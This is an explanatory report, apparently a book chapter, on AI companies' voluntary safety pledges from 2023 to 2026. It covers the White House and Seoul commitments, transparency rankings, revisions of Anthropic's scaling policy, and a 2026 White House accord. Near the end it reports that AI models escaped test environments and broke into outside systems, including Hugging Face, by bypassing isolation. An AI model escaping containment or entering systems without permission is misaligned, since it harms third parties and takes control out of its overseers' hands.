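A famous journal receives far more good papers than it can print, so it loses little by rejecting a trial that was registered late, while a less prestigious journal may need the paper. Browser makers can drop a small certificate authority with little disruption, but users may blame the browser if thousands of sites stop working, which is why removing Symantec took more than a year. Browser makers have since made refusal easier by rejecting only an authority's new certificates. A gatekeeper for AI companies,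 whether an insurer or a large customer, would also have to be able to refuse them without doing itself much harm.

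## AI companies' joint promises, 2023 to 2025

AI companies made their first joint promises to governments, which could embarrass a company that broke its word but could not penalize it. No insurer or customer acted as a gatekeeper. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments at the White House's request. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

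The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, so the prospect of state regulation was part of the arrangement from the start. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders had promised little. In September the White House extended the wording to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The commitments included no means of checking whether anyone complied.

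### What the White House signatories disclosed

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the text. Each of the 16 companies earned a point for an indicator only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

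| Promise | Indicators | What the companies' documents showed |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities, with outside help | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give a government institute access to their models |
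| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | Average score 17 per cent |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Average score 34 per cent |
| Help people recognise AI-made sound and images | 4 | Average score 92 per cent |
| Report what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 7 | All 16 had reported capabilities |
| Research risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection AI had shown that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
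| Apply AI to society's greatest problems | 3 | No company had shown that it helped citizens understand the technology |

The average score was 52 per cent, though it is a point or two higher in other versions of the paper. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent.

Companies scored lowest on average on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17 per cent, which fits its figures for individual companies, but the body also gives an average of 22.9 per cent.

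A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, but the company may still guard its weights. Only the promise about reporting committed companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons to keep security methods secret. Meta, one of the eleven, also has less to protect because it gives away the weights of its main models. A high score can mislead too, because a company can publish a policy that its staff ignore. The study therefore measured disclosure, and companies' conduct could be better or worse than their scores suggest.

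Some points were also very easy to earn. Half of the companies had no model that produced sound or images, so they automatically passed all four indicators on marking such content, which were worth 13 percentage points overall. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

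Two people independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team then discussed the scores on which they differed. About half the answers were yes, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. A gap of a point or two between companies therefore means little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large to be explained by scoring disagreements.

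The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged about 45. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and they had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection AI, scored 37 per cent, below the average of the later group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect rather than a sign that they took the promises more seriously.

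The study has no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that never signed, so it cannot measure the effect of signing. Wang and colleagues recommended that future signatories report after six months what they had done, partly to show whether they had changed anything.

### The Seoul deadline

The companies' next joint promise was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The signatories included Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which made this promise easier to check than the previous one.

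The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also set out what a framework should contain. A company had to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. "In the extreme", a company that could not keep a model below the thresholds would not develop or deploy it at all. This joint pause commitment made no exception for a company whose rivals went ahead.

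It gave companies considerable discretion elsewhere. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, including in the commitment to consider the results of outside evaluations. Companies could withhold sensitive commercial information, and could change their approach if they publicly explained why.

There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep such promises. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not done so by late April 2024.

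When the Seoul deadline passed on 10 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 companies. Ten, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had not met every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises the same tracker, listing six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short.

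Companies faced no penalty for missing the deadline. The number of signatories had risen to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, but Stelling and colleagues counted only 12 companies with a published framework in late 2025. At least eight signatories therefore still had none about ten months after the original deadline.

The frameworks that companies did publish were often vague on the points that mattered most. Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Cohere lowest at 8 and Anthropic highest at 34. Low scores are not surprising, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best practice among the other eleven on each criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so the median company could have done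 much better without developing new methods.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable test, although under the Seoul text it should be possible to assess whether a company had breached a threshold. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, and several judged risk relative to their competitors, a comparison not included in the Seoul text.

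### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over the Seoul promises involved Google, which had published a framework. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models by "meaningful margins", without a model card. Within days it had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the missing model card as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the American government and at international summits.

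Tulsee Doshi, who ran the product, said the release was "experimental" and that Google had already tested the model for safety. The first model card appeared 22 days after release and contained little about those tests. On 28 April Google expanded it to 17 pages and reported improvements in areas such as hacking that were "significant" but not yet dangerous. The expanded card mentioned outside testers without naming them.

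In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of a "troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments.

The accusation that the companies reported late is weaker than it looks. They had promised to report on their models, but neither the White House text nor the Seoul text set a deadline. Still, a safety report is much less useful once millions of people are using the product, and most readers of the promise would probably have expected the report to come out with the product.

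PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* makes a stronger case about another paragraph, in which companies promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders helped to assess their models. Google did not answer reporters' direct questions about this in April, and its reports up to June named no outside tester. It did not tell TIME until August that it had shared the model with the British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, and with three private testers. It also said that the institute received the model only after the public release. The Seoul text did not clearly forbid that, because companies had to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

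Other companies behaved similarly. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, the same delay as Google's first model card. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one. PauseAI said it had chosen Google because its AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London. Since the companies decided what counted as a release or a frontier model, they could nearly always argue that they had kept their promises.

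Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* treats outsiders' uncertainty about whether Google had run the tests at all as a bigger problem than the broken promise. The publicity, a small reputational sanction, did get Google to answer a question it had left open for five months.

### Public scoring and the transparency index

Because press attention is irregular, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT began publishing the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. It scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, which cover matters such as training data, computing power, model risks and the effects of use. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, its founders hoped that public comparison would push companies to improve.

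| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Where the information came from | Researchers' search of public documents | Reports that companies submitted | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six |
| Indicators | Original | Original | Revised, some of them harder |

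Scores rose in the second edition of the index largely because companies disclosed more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average company disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. Other disclosures took almost no effort, such as a statement that the company used no human labour to create training data. The researchers had also asked each company for a report covering every indicator and spent months discussing the answers with employees, so the gain came from this direct contact as well as from the ranking.

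The average then fell by 17 points, nearly back to where it had started. Roughly half of the drop occurred because the 2025 edition added xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them the average would have been about 49. Harder indicators probably explain some of the remaining drop.

But all the companies were scored on the same new indicators, and their results varied widely. Of the nine in both editions, IBM and Writer improved and the other seven declined. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost six points or fewer, which the harder indicators could easily explain. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, and Mistral lost 37 points. Mistral had stopped submitting reports, so it may have lost points for information it would previously have provided. Meta did submit a report, so its drop is better evidence that it actually disclosed less.

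The clearest reversal is at AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer. In 2024 it disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. Its score on the index had risen from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, when it was one of the three most open companies. Even a company that had responded strongly to the index therefore stopped disclosing some information.

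Participation also fell. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 per cent of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. The risk of a low score therefore did not persuade most of them to cooperate. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top.

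IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers in 2025, all sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that buys a model may have to explain it to its own customers or regulators, so, unlike most chatbot users, it has a reason to ask for documentation. This would be consistent with certification schemes, which depend on buyers who care about the certificate. But this is a correlation across only a few companies, and Wan and colleagues attribute the differences to how much each company chose to prioritise transparency.

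Companies disclosed least where disclosure could be expensive. Training data was among the most opaque subjects in all three editions of the academic ranking. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies for copying their work, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company that lists its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence, and it gains little from a higher rank in return.

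### What the companies would have done anyway

Many of the promises that companies kept were also in their commercial interest. All 16 White House signatories described what their models could do, which is useful advertising. Six of the eight companies with sound or image models helped run an industry coalition on labelling such content. The commitments may have prompted some of this, but the evidence cannot show how much the companies would have done anyway for their customers. Protecting weights and paying outsiders to find flaws bring in no sales directly, and companies scored much lower on those promises on average.

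The Seoul promise also described what some companies were already doing. OpenAI had adopted its framework in 2023, and Anna Makanju, one of its vice-presidents, welcomed the commitments as a way to spread such practices, according to The Media Leader's *Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI agree on AI safety commitments*. In its announcement, the UK government asked for frameworks only from companies that had not already published one.

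There is better evidence that the promise affected companies that did not already have a framework. Several published their first in the days before the Paris summit, much as medical researchers rushed to register their trials around the journal editors' deadline. That timing is hard to explain without the promise. The European Union was also preparing rules that would require large developers to write such documents, so some companies might have produced them within a year or so anyway. The promise probably brought publication forward, and may have persuaded a few companies to write a framework they would not otherwise have written.

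A company gives up less by writing a framework than by withholding a finished model, which the Seoul text required if the company could not bring the risk below its own thresholds. A company could avoid reaching that point by setting its thresholds high or by rewriting them as its models improved.

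## AI companies' own safety frameworks and their rewriting, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023 and had rewritten it eight times by July 2026. The film studios barely changed the text of their Production Code for 26 years. AI companies have better reasons to revise, since the chatbots of 2023 have become programs that browse the web and run code on their own. But revision also lets an AI company change a rule it finds too expensive instead of breaking it, an option cotton merchants never had.

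### The if-then rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of conditional promises that if a model had a certain capability, the company would first take certain precautions. For example, if a model knew enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards such capable models would need.

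The pause commitment followed from this rule. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training it or hold back its release. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable.

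Anthropic expected the rule to give its engineers who wanted to launch a model a reason to help finish the safeguards, and it hoped that rivals would copy the rule. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Many of the companies that adopted frameworks later had promised to do so at the Seoul summit, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause.

### Revisions before 2026

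After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had followed its own policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, the tests did not establish the sixfold margin of scale the policy required, and in another, the company had replaced some specified tasks without updating the policy. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed at most a minimal risk to the safety of its models.

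The next version, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. The company argued that short deadlines produced rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but part of any later improvement in compliance would have come from the easier requirements.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of every revision.

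| Version | Effective | Main changes to what Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original if-then rule |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; signs that a model can act on its own now trigger more tests instead of stronger safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No longer promises to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security at ASL-3 no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
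| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause commitment removed; public goals and regular risk reports added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Threshold for automated research clarified; freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The company's oversight trust may request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons revised |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Threshold for automated research revised again; fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; the company must disclose redactions |

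Not every change loosened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, a new power, and version 3.4 made redactions easier to spot. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

### Competitor clauses

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, quotes a narrow exception in the original policy. It let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would also press the American government to regulate. Anthropic made this change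 five months after signing the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to pause that made no exception for rivals.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI added similar provisions within six months. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It set no more specific condition.

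OpenAI was more precise when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than that developer's.

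Meta's February 2025 framework promised to stop developing any model whose risk it rated "critical" and could not reduce. By July 2026, a review panel had judged that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

A competitor clause may be written in good faith. Few firms would keep a promise that might put them out of business, and an exit with stated conditions is more informative than silence. But each company decides for itself whether its rivals have met the conditions. The clauses can also trigger one another. One company's decision to lower its protections may release a second from its promise, whose decision may release a third, until all of them are nearly as lax as the least careful.

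### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. It removed language that had implied a pause, and it specified safeguards only for the next level instead of two levels ahead. Protecting model weights against state-backed thieves, which the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4, became a recommendation for the whole industry instead of something Anthropic would do alone.

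Anthropic also dropped a threshold that it was struggling to show its models had not crossed. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it removed the entry-level threshold and kept only one for automated research, which was roughly the old policy's higher threshold of AI progress at twice its earlier pace.

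Anthropic kept the protections it already had, including ASL-3, and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It also kept a senior official responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its main procedures.

The additions were mostly about disclosure. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose the same danger, its board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes most of its first part to whether the company's models might work against it. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

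In an appendix on how it will respond to competitors, Anthropic says it will delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one like it, or if all the competitors near that threshold can show strong protections that Anthropic has not yet matched. This is a conditional pause commitment, but its conditions seldom hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will hardly ever have clear evidence that nobody else is close. And because rivals' published frameworks are so vague, as Stelling and colleagues found, Anthropic can hardly know how well every rival protects its models.

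### The ASL-3 protections of 2025

The best evidence that a framework changed what a company did, despite some burden to the company, comes from May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections with the release of Claude Opus 4. The protections include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights.

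Anthropic was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic could have argued that the rule did not yet apply, but it chose to apply it. The company credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers.

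The cost was modest, though, since Anthropic calls it "reasonable" and the launch went ahead. Some other companies have installed similar classifiers, so Anthropic might have done so eventually without a rule. Anthropic had also made the rule slightly easier to meet eight days earlier. Version 2.2 stated that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, including employees working alone as well as those compromised by a foreign state. Anthropic said that someone seeking a weapon is more likely to trick the public model than to steal its weights, and that few employees could steal them. That may well be right, but a company that had found it could not meet the old wording would have made the same change at the same time.

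### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic reached the next threshold nine months after it dropped the pause commitment. Version 3.4 defines automated research as either a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The doubling must plausibly result in large part from AI doing the research, and must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

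Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year companies triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods, which multiplies effective scale by 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled if effective scale grows 81-fold in one year. Researchers working twice as fast would not necessarily achieve that.

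Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated that the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

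While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had shown. Zinner, whose newsletter compares three versions of the filing, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so securities law may have done more than the safety policy to prompt the statement at that time.

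Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits the company to several projects, none of which requires a pause. It must keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, run systematic tests of how its models behave, pursue ambitious security research, and publish Risk Reports with outside review. It must also become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a version of that last goal, limited to classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, as complete in October, almost three months ahead of its target.

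### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic nonetheless delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, as Amodei announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its makers intend. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

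The company made other sacrifices. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It also adopted a trial 14-day wait between training a model that advances the field and using it to help build the next. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for a law that would cover everyone. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer Anthropic thinks it could wait if its competitors had to wait too.

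The delay is better evidence than the ASL-3 case that Anthropic will give up a competitive advantage for safety, because a lead of a few months is worth a great deal to an AI company. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in the AI race. The delay is weaker evidence that the framework binds the company, since no clause of version 3.4 required it. Anthropic chose the length and will judge for itself when the model is ready. In February it had argued that it could not promise to pause alone, and in November it stopped for a while without having promised to. Those positions are consistent, but without a promise outsiders cannot count on another delay.

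It is also unclear whether the company delayed because of pressure from critics, because it was worried about the new threshold, or both. Eleven days before the announcement, more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab.

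Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day. If investors were rewarding the delay, pausing may hurt a company less than its executives fear. But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could also have pushed the price up.

### Was version 3.0 a broken promise?

Anthropic's case for version 3.0 is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company stops while the others continue, the others will soon build equally dangerous models, perhaps with weaker protections. The company that stopped will lack the advanced models it needs for safety research and lose some of its influence on policy. Pausing alone could therefore leave the world less safe. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI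 safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

Anthropic also found that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Williams and Freund argue that if crossing a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed one. Removing that penalty may therefore make reports more honest. The November filing is at least consistent with this, because Anthropic declared the threshold met from forecasts when it could have waited for firmer evidence.

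The argument about competitors is harder to accept in full. It assumes that a pause would not change what others did, although a leading company that stopped because it thought its own model too dangerous might alarm governments into acting. It also assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than those that would overtake it. Most importantly, every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. Anthropic's own answer is to regulate all developers at once. Williams and Freund thought in March that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own reasoning implied. Amodei's November essay partly answers that complaint by proposing legislation to limit the pace of development.

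They began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, and they preferred a company that was open about its limits to one that retained a promise it would not honour. They also valued the Risk Reports. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without disclosing more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added their competitor clauses about a year earlier, so version 3.0 did not cause at least that part of the loosening.

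The critics' complaint is about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* to what extent Anthropic broke promises and had benefited from people who relied on them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. One reader commented under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him to treat the policy as an explicit commitment and to hold the company to it.

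Both sides describe the same policy accurately. Cotton arbitrators, who looked only at the written rules, would probably have found for Karnofsky, because the text included the right to revise. But people outside the company acted on what it and its staff told them, and a norm that works through reputation depends on what those people understood. The escape clause is also a weaker defence than it looks, because Anthropic did not invoke it. The company wrote that no developer had yet had to pause while others continued, and that it was changing the policy in case this happened.

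### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on published policies, research and disclosures, along with a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | Overall grade or rank | Answered the survey |
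|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (first) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes |
| Meta | Fourth, up from sixth | Yes |
| xAI | Fail (seventh, down from fourth) | No |
| DeepSeek | Fail | No |
| Mistral | Fail | No |

The companies did worst on existential safety, the category that covers whether they could keep control of a very capable system. The reviewers credited their research on how models reason and their plans for a loss of control, but judged these inadequate.

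The institute has long pressed for strong action against AI risk, and its panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. A panel less worried about extinction might have given higher grades or counted existential safety less heavily. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair point about controlling how people use a model, but a company can test a model and publish the results whether or not it releases the weights.

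The finding about pause commitments depends much less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new documents. The texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their promises more conditional, and Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause. Whether this amounts to "moving the goalposts", as the panel put it, depends partly on whether one thinks the original commitments were sensible.

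### What a company gains and loses by breaking a pledge

In Milgrom, North and Weingast's model, medieval traders keep their word when the future income they would lose by cheating is worth more than the gain. The same comparison applies to an AI company's commitment to pause. The figures that follow are invented.

Suppose a company's new model crosses a danger threshold before the protections are ready. Waiting six months would cost $6 billion. If the company launches anyway, some customers and staff leave, which costs it $1 billion a year from the next year on. If the company values each year's money at 0.9 of the previous year's (δ = 0.9), that loss is worth 1 × 0.9/0.1 = $9 billion today, so it does better to wait.

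| Invented case | Gain from launching | Yearly loss | δ | Total loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | $6 billion | $1 billion | 0.9 | $9 billion | Pause |
| Company cares less about later years | $6 billion | $1 billion | 0.8 | $4 billion | Launch |
| Pause lasts a year | $12 billion | $1 billion | 0.9 | $9 billion | Launch |
| Pause lasts a year, but most customers leave | $12 billion | $10 billion | 0.8 | $40 billion | Pause |

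A company that believes the next two or three years will decide who leads the industry gives later years little weight, so its δ is low. Anthropic seems to see its position much this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original October prospectus as saying that the company would lose to its rivals without AI that speeds up its own research. The gain from continuing development is therefore largest at the threshold for automated research, where a pause would matter most.

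Rewriting the pledge beforehand also reduces the yearly loss. Williams and Freund expect that a launch in breach of a pause commitment would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. They do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admits an unacceptable risk and defends the launch. Rewriting the rules in this way was difficult in the cotton trade because merchants and mills both had to ratify any change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

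The last row of the table, in which most customers leave, has no parallel among AI companies so far. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record. Investors clearly did not shut the company out, though nobody knows whether it would have raised more had it kept the commitment.

Employees may be a stronger check, because skilled researchers are scarce. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. This is his own account of a strategy he favours, but losing researchers is a real sanction, and Anthropic could also face it when its safety researchers leave.

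Both sanctions work only if customers and researchers can move to a company with stronger commitments. Anyone looking for a firm pause commitment in 2026 would have found that all four leading American developers had weakened theirs, and that the best safety grade any company had was a C+. Suppliers of chips and computing power could in principle refuse to serve a company that broke its word, since every developer depends on them. But they earn more when their customers train more models, so refusing would reduce their own revenue.

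## Auditors, state laws and antitrust suits around AI, 2025 to December 2026

The companies that wrote safety frameworks have mostly judged for themselves whether they kept them. That began to change in 2026, when the largest American developers agreed to hire outside auditors and several governments made parts of the frameworks enforceable. In the same months, a group of chatbot subscribers sued, arguing that rival developers who favour slowing down together are breaking antitrust law.

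### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official name for AI of every kind. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which build models and run two of the largest cloud services, did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies training and deploying the most capable models should have:

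1. Internal controls that track a model's abilities and alignment during training and after release, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

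The words about hacking were a response to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models got out of their test environments. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

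These companies already had internal controls, which had failed. Deutscher adds that the six had already adopted several of the accord's practices, so keeping that part of the promise requires nothing new of them. The board committee may be the most useful addition. Duball summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. A committee that heard directly from the safety team would have learned of those concerns, though it might not have acted on them.

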